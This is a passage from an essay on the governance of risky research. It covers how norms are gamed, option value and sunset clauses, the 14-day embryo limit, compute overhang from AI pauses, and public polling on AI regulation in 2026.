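Norms are usually vaguer than laws, so people can often claim to follow them without finding a loophole. Shortly before He Jiankui announced the birth of the gene-edited twins, he and his colleagues published a journal article proposing five ethical principles for such work. These included using gene editing only for serious disease, never for vanity, and respecting the child's autonomy. Almost any experimenter could claim to follow principles like these. The journal later retracted their article, partly because they hadn't disclosed their own experiment.

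AI companies' promises to pause have the same weakness, and a company can withdraw them, as Anthropic did. SB 53 is meant to make promises firmer by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but this also gives them a reason to promise less. Skipping a test can break the law if the company committed to that particular test, but probably not if it committed only to "appropriate" testing.

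Self-assessment lets people appear to follow a norm without doing so, as chemical firms could under Responsible Care. People can also forge proof of compliance, as a Chinese court found He Jiankui's team had done with the ethics committee approval that researchers are supposed to get.

Researchers can sometimes avoid a norm by renaming their work without changing what they do. In the 1980s some supporters of embryo research began to call an embryo in its first two weeks a "pre-embryo". They had a scientific argument for the term, since many of the early cells become the placenta and not the body. Opponents replied that the word had been invented to make the research sound acceptable. If AI researchers agreed to stop everything except safety research, a similar dispute would arise over what counts as safety, because making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work but also makes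 the model more useful.

Finally, people can do restricted work in another country. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, helped a Jordanian couple have a son using an egg that contained a small amount of DNA from another woman. This was meant to keep the child from inheriting a fatal disease. Restrictions in the United States would have prevented Zhang from completing the treatment there, so he transferred the embryo in Mexico, where he said there were "no rules". Zhang announced what he had done, and the American drug regulator later warned him to stop marketing the technique.

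Research can move abroad to escape either a law or a norm, but it can also escape a norm without leaving the country. A researcher who leaves a university for a private company may find that the new colleagues admire work that the old ones condemned.

### Which failures outsiders can detect

Outsiders can sometimes detect gaming by measuring the danger in a way the people they are checking didn't expect. Because Volkswagen knew what the official emissions test involved, it was able for years to sell diesel cars with software that recognised the test and reduced pollution only while it ran. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from ordinary roads, where some of the cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the cheating to American regulators in 2015.

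| Form of gaming | What outsiders may notice | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just below a threshold | Too many projects just under the line | Which projects shrank on purpose |
| Passing a test that misses the danger | Different results under other conditions | Failures nobody thinks to look for |
| Making a vague promise | Later changes to the wording | Whether anyone kept it |
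| Grading oneself generously | Accidents | The evidence behind the grade |
| Relabelling | Familiar methods under a new name | Unpublished work |
| Moving elsewhere | Announcements, papers, patients | Work that the researcher keeps quiet |

Gaming is easier to detect when a rule is precise, but only if the measurement is public. Economists could find the crowding among French companies because they had records of how many people each one employed. *Data-Centric AI Governance* notes that most developers of well-known commercial models don't publish their training compute, so outsiders would struggle to find a similar cluster just below 10^25 operations. The firms that rent out computing power could see it if a regulator asked them.

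When a norm is vague, outsiders may know everything a company did and still be unable to show that it broke its promise. Publishing the promise at least exposes later changes, which is how the public learned that Anthropic had dropped its pledge. Other specialists can recognise relabelled research fairly easily, but they may also benefit from the new name.

The most useful check on AI companies would be direct access to their models. The Commission gained the power to demand this in August 2026, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 is right and the unit doesn't grow, each person will have four to five models to check.

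## Whether restraint can be undone

A regulator may learn after a few years that a danger was imaginary, or that a rule has stopped the wrong projects. Correcting a mistake can mean undoing a harm, lifting a restraint, or restoring a restraint lifted too soon. One of these may be easy even when another is impossible.

American limits on funding for human fetal tissue research, for example, were easy to lift and reimpose, but the research was slower to return. Donald Trump's first administration cut off most of this funding in June 2019, Joe Biden's administration restored it in 2021, and NIH ended it again in January 2026, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). NIH spent $115 million on the research in 2018 but only $53 million in 2024, three years after Biden's reversal. Some scientists had probably moved to substitutes, such as miniature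 organs grown from a patient's cells. Others may not have wanted to build careers on funding that the next election could end.

### The value of waiting

Economists first worked out the case for delaying irreversible decisions by thinking about land use. Suppose a government can build on a wilderness now or decide later. Building would destroy the wilderness permanently. By waiting, the government may learn how much people value the place, and it can still build. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by the French economist Claude Henry showed that this flexibility has a value of its own, now usually called option value.

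*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple two-period version. A government that will learn the truth before the second period can choose the better course in each possible case, while one that won't has to choose the course that is better on average. Option value is the difference between the two expected results. It can't be negative, because a government that learns the truth could ignore it.

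The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose a line of research has a 0.8 probability of being safe, and that it yields 10 if it is safe and loses 30 if it isn't. Proceeding now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting would reveal whether the research is safe, but the delay would reduce the yield of safe research from 10 to 7. Nobody would go ahead with research found to be dangerous, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6.

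A funder who ignored the chance to learn would compare 2 with 0 and proceed at once. But option value doesn't always justify delay, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) emphasise in *Quasi-Option Value*. With these payoffs, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is above about 9%. If people could repair enough of the damage to reduce the loss from 30 to 5, proceeding now would be worth 7, and it would make sense to start and fix any problems later.

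The figure of 5.6 applies if the pause ends once researchers have shown that the work is safe. If the pause instead becomes permanent with probability s, waiting is worth 5.6(1 − s) and is the better choice only when s is below about 0.64. Waiting can therefore be better even if bureaucratic failure is more likely than not to make the pause permanent, but this depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. If the loss were 20 instead of 30, s would have to be below about 0.29.

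A pause can also end too soon. Suppose that with probability e, competition ends it before anyone knows the answer, and researchers then go ahead anyway. They have lost time, and the research is now worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 30 = −0.4. Waiting is therefore worth 5.6 − 6e, which is better than proceeding at once only when e is below 0.6. Laws are more likely to fail by lasting too long, and voluntary pauses by ending too early.

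All of this assumes that people learn by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases where people can learn only by going ahead, as when an oil company must drill to find out whether there is oil. If people learn nothing by waiting, the argument for delay largely disappears. They thought environmental questions were usually different, because biologists can study a forest without anyone cutting it down.

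Dangerous research is often somewhere in between. Biologists learned partly from experiments in secure laboratories that recombinant DNA was safer than they had feared. In the example above, a small trial that revealed the answer but risked only a tenth of the loss would be worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 3 = 5, nearly as much as waiting. Such a trial is much less attractive with a contagious virus, since one infected technician might start an epidemic.

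Precaution can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die while a safe treatment is on hold. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover. In the worked example, waiting stops being worthwhile if the delay loses more than 7.5 of the 10 that safe research would yield.

### The day-care experiment

Restoring a restraint is hardest when people have come to see the behaviour differently. The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. The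 six centres dropped the fine after week 16.

The averages below follow from the figures for each centre.

| Late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled lateness, and removing it didn't bring lateness back down. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they can't rule out either. Parents may have been punctual because they didn't know what would happen if they were often late, then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. Or they may have felt it was wrong to exploit a teacher's kindness until the fine turned her time into a service they could buy, and they kept treating it as one when the price fell to zero.

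How to restore a restraint depends on which explanation is right. If parents had only learned that the penalty was small, a believable threat of a larger one should work. If they had stopped feeling guilty, the centres would have to persuade them that lateness was wrong, which is harder to do by posting a notice.

People have drawn stronger conclusions from the experiment than it supports. The fine was tiny, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough one would reduce lateness. They also followed the parents for only four weeks after the fine ended. In later online surveys based on the same situation, people said a fine would make them more punctual, and they returned to their original answers when it was removed. People may not know how they would behave, but the surveys are still a reason for caution about the experiment.

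A French town got the opposite result from a real fine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the 32 after-school centres run by Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. The town introduced a penalty in January 2013, and late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Officials designed the penalty with a group that included parents, and they justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. Parents who were later or richer paid more, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study compares only two years in one town, so other changes may have helped, but it suggests that a fine can support a norm.

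For research, the main lesson is that companies may come to see a weak penalty as an ordinary business cost. The maximum fine under California's AI law, $1 million per violation, is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's strictest duties, so such a company might see it that way. A prison sentence is much harder to see as a business cost. According to UA.News (2026), Japan already prohibited implanting gene-edited embryos but had no penalty for it, and in July 2026 it passed a law that adds criminal penalties from July 2027. Japanese doctors would probably not take the new penalties as permission to implant such embryos.

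Scientists also depend more on each other's good opinion than the late-arriving parents did. A parent who has paid the fine can forget about it, but a scientist who has paid one still has to find collaborators, referees and students. The experiment therefore can't show that enforcing a research norm by law would destroy the norm, or that scientists who had stopped observing a norm would not return to it.

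### What makes rules and norms last

A rule can stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. The agency staff who are paid to administer it know it well and may get the blame if they relax it and something goes wrong. Companies that have already paid to comply may not want newcomers to avoid the same expense. Even if nobody defends the rule, a legislature has to find time to repeal it. In the United States, both houses of Congress and usually the president have to agree to a repeal. Since 1983, the Supreme Court has also required federal agencies to give good reasons for withdrawing a regulation.

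A norm can continue without anyone voting to renew it. Students learn it along with the techniques of their field, and respected scientists have often defended it in public and would be embarrassed to change their minds. But if teachers stop mentioning a norm, a new generation may not know that it existed. It can also weaken quickly when a famous laboratory breaks it and suffers no consequences, because other scientists then learn that breaking it is less dangerous to their careers than they thought.

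| Restraint | Who can lift it | Who can bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in a statute | The legislature | The legislature, if there is still a majority for it |
| Condition on government grants | Usually the administration in office | The same administration or the next one |
| Guideline of a scientific society | The society | The society, if scientists will still follow it |
| Norm without written guidelines | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
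| Company's promise | Its executives | Its executives, though rivals may not believe them |

Legislatures are slow to act, which helps keep a law in place but also makes it hard to restore after repeal. Funding conditions are easier to impose and to lift. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines as the evidence improved, and officials ended the 2014 pause on funding dangerous virus experiments three years later without asking Congress. Companies can move even faster, and some of the AI training pauses of 2026 lasted only two weeks.

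### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. This reverses the effect of legislative inertia, because people who want to keep the rule have to assemble a majority. In principle, it also forces the legislature to re-examine the evidence.

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar new inventions for five years, one of the earliest sunset clauses on a new technology. Russia wanted a permanent ban, but the American delegate, William Crozier, successfully argued for the time limit because nobody yet knew what aircraft would be able to do. Arrow and Fisher later reasoned in much the same way. When governments met again in 1907, aircraft looked more useful and several major powers refused to renew the ban, and in 1911 Italy bombed Ottoman troops in Libya from an aeroplane.

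Israel had a better experience with a temporary ban on research that hardly anyone was in a hurry to do. In 1999 its parliament banned human reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes for five years to allow time to study the ethical and scientific questions. It later extended the ban more than once. An American advisory commission had recommended a similar ban on cloning in 1997, but Congress never passed one.

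A temporary restriction can also last for decades. Since 1996, a provision in the annual US budget has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The provision expires each year unless Congress renews it, and Congress keeps renewing it with the rest of the bill. Legislators rarely have to debate it because leaving it in takes less effort than removing it.

The value of a sunset clause depends on whether the rule is more likely to last too long or to end too early. If the pause in the worked example has a 50% chance of becoming permanent, it is worth 2.8. A sunset clause that cut this chance to 10% but added a 20% chance of ending the pause before anyone knew the answer would raise the pause's value to about 3.8. If the chance of ending too early were above about 37%, the clause would lower the pause's value.

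Legislators can improve these odds by paying for research and setting the expiry date after the results are due. They could also let a rule end whenever researchers meet a stated condition. That is safer if the condition is clear, but an opponent of the research can claim indefinitely that a vague condition hasn't been met.

### The 14-day guideline after 2021

The recent history of the 14-day limit on growing human embryos allows a direct comparison between a guideline and a law. The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) have no legal force, but journals and researchers widely accept them. On 26 May 2021 the ISSCR removed its ban on growing embryos past 14 days, without setting a new limit.

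The society's experts tried to stop people from reading this as permission. Kathy Niakan, who helped write the guidelines, said the change was "not a green light" and that going ahead would be irresponsible and in many places illegal, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Barrier to Human Embryo Research Lifted* (2021). The society wanted public discussion first, and experiments could follow only under special oversight, according to Progress Educational Trust's *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines allow for possibility of extending*. Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the group responsible, told The Independent that the rules had been "relaxed" but that "we haven't abandoned them". Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body* was less careful and said that the society had "torn up" the limit.

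A fairly small group had made the change. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, counted ten people on the steering committee and 35 in the working groups, and noted that they included some of the researchers behind the 2016 experiments that had nearly reached the limit. The members understood the science very well, but some stood to gain from a looser rule. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, complained in *Dropping Limits, Pushing Envelopes* (2021) that the society had consulted no members of the public and that some of its recommendations conflicted with national laws.

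National restrictions did not change. In *The 14-day rule*, Lovell-Badge (2022) reported that, of 22 countries that do a lot of research, twelve had a 14-day limit in law or guidelines, Switzerland had a seven-day limit, and five prohibited research on human embryos altogether. Only four, including the United States, had no such national restriction. The society's decision therefore mattered most in the few countries where its guideline had been the main obstacle, and even there it didn't lead to an obvious rush to grow embryos for longer.

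A 2004 Canadian law forbids keeping an embryo outside a woman's body after the fourteenth day of development, not counting time spent frozen. A commentary published by the Royal Society of Canada called the ISSCR's decision to remove the old limit a mistake, and argued that a real public discussion would have to consider shortening the limit as well as extending it. The complaint is fair because the ISSCR removed the limit before the discussion it had asked for took place.

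The Dutch parliament has since deliberately kept the limit. On 10 November 2026 the Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Until then, scientists could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which were too developed for studying the first hours after fertilisation. The new law forbids implanting the embryos and still requires scientists to stop at 14 days, although the country's Health Council had recommended 28 days in 2023.

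Inertia can't explain the Dutch vote, because legislators were rewriting the law anyway. They may have sincerely supported the limit or kept it to win over doubtful colleagues. The bill passed by three votes, so two senators changing sides would have defeated it. In either case, the limit was still politically useful even though scientists had come to see it as outdated.

Scientific societies sometimes tighten their rules as well as loosen them. In 2025 the ISSCR tightened its guidance on embryo models and said that nobody should try to grow them to the point where they might survive. The society could probably still bring back the 14-day guideline, because laboratories have little to give up at present. That would be harder once they had spent money on longer experiments and published useful results.

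### Whether a pause makes later progress more sudden

Research may advance suddenly when a restraint is lifted, because improvements have built up in the meantime. Critics of AI pauses call this build-up an overhang. If companies stop training larger models but factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, the first developer to start again can use several years of improvements at once. Grace lists two related objections she has heard, that faster work now makes progress smoother and that it may leave less room for rapid progress later.

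When training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If a two-year pause stopped training but did not slow this growth, the first model trained afterwards could have the equivalent of 144 times as much compute as the last model before the pause. Developers would have reached that level at the same time without a pause, but people would have had two years to get used to the models in between. Such a pause would be worse than no pause, apart from any safety research done in the meantime.

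But much of the growth in compute comes from companies spending more, and investors have little reason to pay for a giant training cluster that nobody is allowed to use. Researchers also need large experiments to find out which methods work. If growth fell to twofold a year during the pause, the jump at the end would be fourfold, and AI would be about 17 months behind where it would have been without the pause.

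The main question is how far growth would fall, which depends on what the pause covers. Companies also buy chips to run existing models for customers and could later use many of those chips for training, so a pause on training alone would probably leave a substantial overhang. This is one reason to restrict chip production and research on algorithms as well, as the draft international agreement would. Such a pause would be much harder to achieve and enforce, however. A simpler precaution is to raise the permitted size of training runs in steps when the pause ends, so that nobody can use the whole build-up at once.

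The size of the overhang also depends on how long the pause lasts. At twelvefold annual growth, a two-week pause would build up an overhang of about 10%, which is hardly worth worrying about, while a six-month pause would build up one of about 3.5-fold. Grace criticises the habit of treating any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. People who raise the overhang objection sometimes make a similar mistake by treating any build-up as dangerous.

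In other fields, a long interruption has sometimes left people less able to resume. American companies started construction on almost no nuclear reactors between the late 1970s and 2013. When a utility in Georgia then built two, they were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because few American firms had recent experience. AI developers might not lose their skills this way, since a model is easy to store and copy. But talented researchers would probably find other work during a long halt, and some of what they know isn't written down.

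### Restraint before a technology exists

Many people think that a technology is easiest to restrain before anyone has built it, because nobody has yet invested in it, no workers depend on it and no customers would miss it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out in 1980 that while a technology is new enough to control easily, people don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it has become expensive to change.

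The 14-day limit is good evidence for the first half of his argument. Scientists gave up almost nothing by accepting it, because they couldn't yet keep embryos alive that long. The 1995 agreement banning laser weapons designed to blind people also came before any army had used them widely. More recently, the American government barred funding for mirror organisms while they were still hypothetical.

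These cases may make early restraint look more effective than it is. An early promise is easy to make partly because nobody has had to keep it yet, and governments readily give up a weapon that their generals don't much want. The ban on bombing from balloons was also early, and it collapsed as soon as aircraft became useful. The ISSCR's limit lasted only five years after scientists came close to reaching it.

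Late restraint is also possible. Companies had been selling chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, for about half a century before governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them. The chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and by then the evidence was strong and manufacturers were developing substitutes. A late agreement like this is harder to imagine for a dangerous technology that has no substitute and gives no warning signs.

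Early restraint also means acting on many false alarms. Suppose restraining a technology costs $1 million early and $20 million late, and one feared technology in ten is really dangerous. Restraining all ten early costs $10 million, half as much as restraining the dangerous one late, and it also prevents the harm that one would do in the meantime. But if one of the other nine would have become a medicine worth $30 million, restraining them all early was the worse choice. People could easily overlook that loss, because few people campaign for a medicine that hasn't been invented.

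It is hard to say whether AI development is now at an early or late stage. No system much more capable than any human exists yet, but the companies trying to build one already have factories, customers and political influence. Grace also lists the objection that safety research works best just before a dangerous system arrives, when researchers can study similar systems. If so, the best time to pause would be as late as possible, but the pressure to continue would then be greatest and a small misjudgement could be disastrous.

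One way around this is to agree on the conditions for stopping before anyone knows who will be ahead. Anthropic made a similar commitment on its own in 2023 and dropped it in 2026, when keeping it looked likely to become expensive. An early commitment is more likely to survive if the people who made it can't cancel it alone. British embryologists, for example, have had to stop growing embryos at 14 days whatever their professional society thinks, because only Parliament can change the limit.

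## How the public judges risk and which precautions it prefers

Parliaments answer to voters, and voters often judge danger differently from the scientists who advise governments. Psychologists began studying the difference in the 1970s, when people were arguing about nuclear power and pesticides. Their work helps explain recent polls in which most Americans want AI developed more slowly but few want it stopped.

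### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues in Oregon asked volunteers to rate 30 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on seven-point scales. The scales covered questions such as whether people take the risk by choice, whether the hazard kills people one at a time or many at once, and how much people dread it. Slovic later reported results for 81 hazards and more scales. Psychologists call this the psychometric approach because it measures attitudes with ratings.

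Many of the ratings were correlated. For example, people who dreaded a hazard usually also thought it catastrophic and hard to control. Slovic's group used factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying groups of correlated ratings, and found that two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards.

| Factor | What raises the score | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
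| Dread | Uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, unfair, involuntary | Nuclear war, nerve gas | Caffeine, aspirin |
| Unknown | New, invisible, delayed, poorly understood by science | Genetic engineering, radioactive waste | Handguns, bicycles |

The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Expected deaths predicted this preference much less well. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards, while a panel of experts ranked it 20th. The experts' risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for three groups of ordinary people.

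Ignorance explains only part of this gap. The League members seem to have feared a rare catastrophe, not the deaths in a normal year. They expected nuclear power to kill about 20 Americans in an average year, fewer than anything else on the list, but about a hundred times as many in a disastrous year.

Slovic thought the public's judgments of risk were often reasonable. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year and another has a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000. The expected deaths are the same, but the second could destroy a whole town. People may also object more to a danger that someone else has imposed on them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied that governments that follow public fears save fewer lives. If preventing a death costs $10 million for a dreaded hazard and $1 million for one people don't dread, a budget of $100 million could save 10 people from the first or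 100 from the second.

Sunstein's objection is strong when the death rate is known. It is weaker against fears of an altered virus that has never escaped, or of AI systems that nobody has built yet, because there is no death rate for the public to ignore. Both risks would probably score high on the dread and unknown factors, so the psychometric research predicts strong demand to regulate them whether or not the danger is real.

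Emily Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the original study with Americans online almost forty years later and found much the same two factors. But the factors describe average ratings of hazards much better than they describe individuals' ratings, because averaging removes most of the disagreement between people. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg estimated that they explain only about a fifth of the differences between people's perceptions of risk. He also found that people react to the sense that a technology tampers with nature, which the original scales had left out.

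### Feelings and loyalties

The riskier people think a technology is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is, even though technologies that stay in use despite serious risks usually have large benefits. Slovic and his colleagues explained this by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their general feeling about it.

Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested the idea in 2000 by giving students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described either the risk or the benefit as high or low. Students who read that the benefit was high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although the text hadn't mentioned risk. The correlation between judgements of risk and benefit was −0.74, though the 95% interval was very wide (−0.92 to −0.30). Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated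 the experiment in 2022 with many more people and again found a strong negative relationship. They did not replicate one effect, however. Telling people that a technology had few benefits didn't make them think it riskier. Campaigners who want people to fear AI may therefore achieve little by arguing that it is useless.

Feelings about a technology can also come from a person's group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the term cultural cognition for the tendency to accept or dismiss a danger according to the values of the people one identifies with. In a study of 1,540 American adults published in 2012, he and his colleagues compared people who favour hierarchy and individual freedom with those who favour equality and collective action. Scientific knowledge had almost no relationship with concern about climate change (a correlation of −0.05), whereas people who knew more science should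 have been more worried if the disagreement came from ignorance. The gap between the two groups was widest among the people who were best at science and arithmetic.

An earlier experiment by Kahan's group is closer to the case of new research. The researchers gave balanced information about nanotechnology to some of more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about it. People who didn't read the information differed little by cultural outlook, but those who read it split along cultural lines, each group taking from it what suited its outlook. Public education about a new danger could therefore make agreement harder to reach.

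Later work has weakened the theory somewhat. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues repeated a related experiment by Kahan with about 3,000 Americans. People did misread figures in ways that suited their politics, but those who were good with numbers were no more prone to this than the rest. Sjöberg found that general worldviews accounted for only 5–10% of the variation in how people perceive risks. Culture may matter a lot for a few issues that political parties have fought over for years, such as climate change, and very little for most others.

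### A seven-country experiment on AI rules

Most surveys measure what people think of one thing at a time, so they can't show what people would give up to get it. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages of features. Researchers assign the features at random, so they can work out how much each one affects the choice.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national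 or international. People chose the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the preference for governments over companies or the preference for international over national rules. It was nearly the same for work, policing and war.

The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. Without those pairs, the gap is 12 / 0.57, or about 21 points, so people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time when the purposes differed. The equivalent figure is about 53% for both government control and international rules.

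| Country | Support for regulating AI (1–7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but not statistically significant | Governments | National |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
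| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

The exceptions matter because the only two countries whose citizens showed no preference for international rules are the two that lead in AI. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade policy, where opinion also tends to follow a country's competitive position. They suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to company control because their states are less able to oversee complicated technology. Chinese respondents showed the strongest preference for government control among the seven countries, but people in an authoritarian country may hesitate to tell a survey company that they would rather trust someone else.

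People who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly, as the psychometric work would predict. Being on the left or the right made no difference to the kind of regulation people wanted. This is evidence against cultural cognition, though left and right only roughly match Kahan's worldviews. Educated, well-paid professionals and managers cared somewhat less than others about safety and more about keeping companies from writing the rules. Since legislators tend to come from this group, they may underestimate how cautious their voters are.

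About 39% of the experiment's participants failed a test of whether they were reading the questions, although the results were slightly stronger among those who passed. The paper's main text describes a modest preference for safety in India, but according to the supplement, that preference fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers weighted the sample to match the population. Because participants could choose only safety or innovation, the experiment also couldn't detect people who think that good rules would promote both.

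### American polls in 2026

American pollsters have often asked whether AI is moving too fast. Three polls from 2026 used similar answer options but covered different subjects. In January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported on the pace at which people are using AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers how quickly AI is "advancing". Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives the results of a September poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, about how quickly AI technology is developing in the United States.

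| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | Not reported |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | About a quarter | 8% | Not reported |

The Associated Press story on the September poll, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives 27% for "about right", so AP-NORC probably rounded that figure to a "quarter".

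A fourth poll, also from September, found less concern. Half of the 1,502 registered voters surveyed thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Alex Bores, who had lost a race for Congress after the AI industry campaigned against him, had just launched the group that commissioned the poll. The group would presumably have welcomed a higher number, which makes the result more believable.

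Most people also want the government to do more. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published in March, 74% of adults answered no when asked whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", up from 69% a year earlier. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May, and 80% said regulation should put protecting the public first, while 19% chose promoting innovation. The same voters were almost evenly divided on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%), much like the Americans in the seven-country experiment. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently.

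People most favour broad precautions. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half rated technological innovation that highly. Specific duties can also be popular, at least when they fall on others. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), fewer than 6% disagreed that schools should disclose when they use AI to evaluate students.

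Americans are much less sure who should be in charge. In the January Fox News poll, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. People can consistently want an activity regulated and doubt the regulators, but opponents of any particular law can use those doubts to argue against it.

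The parties may be moving apart. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll the figures were 76% and 54%. The questions were worded differently, which may explain some of the difference. But Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats trusted AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. Donald Trump has since become closely associated with rapid AI development. If partisans are taking their view of the danger from their leaders, cultural cognition could predict opinion on AI better than it did in 2025.

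### Slower, but faster than China

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

These answers are less contradictory than they look, because "faster than China" describes relative speed. If the United States is advancing at 10 units a year and China at 8, the United States could slow to 9 and still be faster. It could slow much further if China slowed as well.

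The majorities may also consist of different people. If 60% of a country wants AI slowed, 60% opposes stopping it and 60% wants to beat China, it is possible that nobody holds all three views. The first two majorities could overlap in only 20% of the population, and the third could come entirely from the other 80%. So polls can show majority support for each of several views when hardly any citizen holds them all, and a politician who tries to satisfy all three majorities may fully satisfy few voters.

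Another reason is that people who answer questions separately don't have to choose between the things they want. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll that made voters choose. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Similarly, in AP-NORC's ratings, slightly under half of adults thought competing with China was highly important, far fewer than said so about human control. On this evidence, most Americans want their country to stay ahead in AI but care more about safety.

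That doesn't show that they would accept falling behind China. When voters answered the December question, they weren't told that caution would put China ahead, and they could have assumed that the United States would stay ahead anyway. They might answer quite differently if told that a pause would make the United States lose its lead in six months. Those who drafted the proposed international agreement think a unilateral pause might do so.

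Support for pausing AI also depends on how long people expect the pause to last. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the charity behind the 2023 pause letter, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven". Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third must have supported both. They may have imagined a pause of a year or two followed by careful progress. Fewer people would probably support a pause if they were told it might never end.

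### When fear increases support

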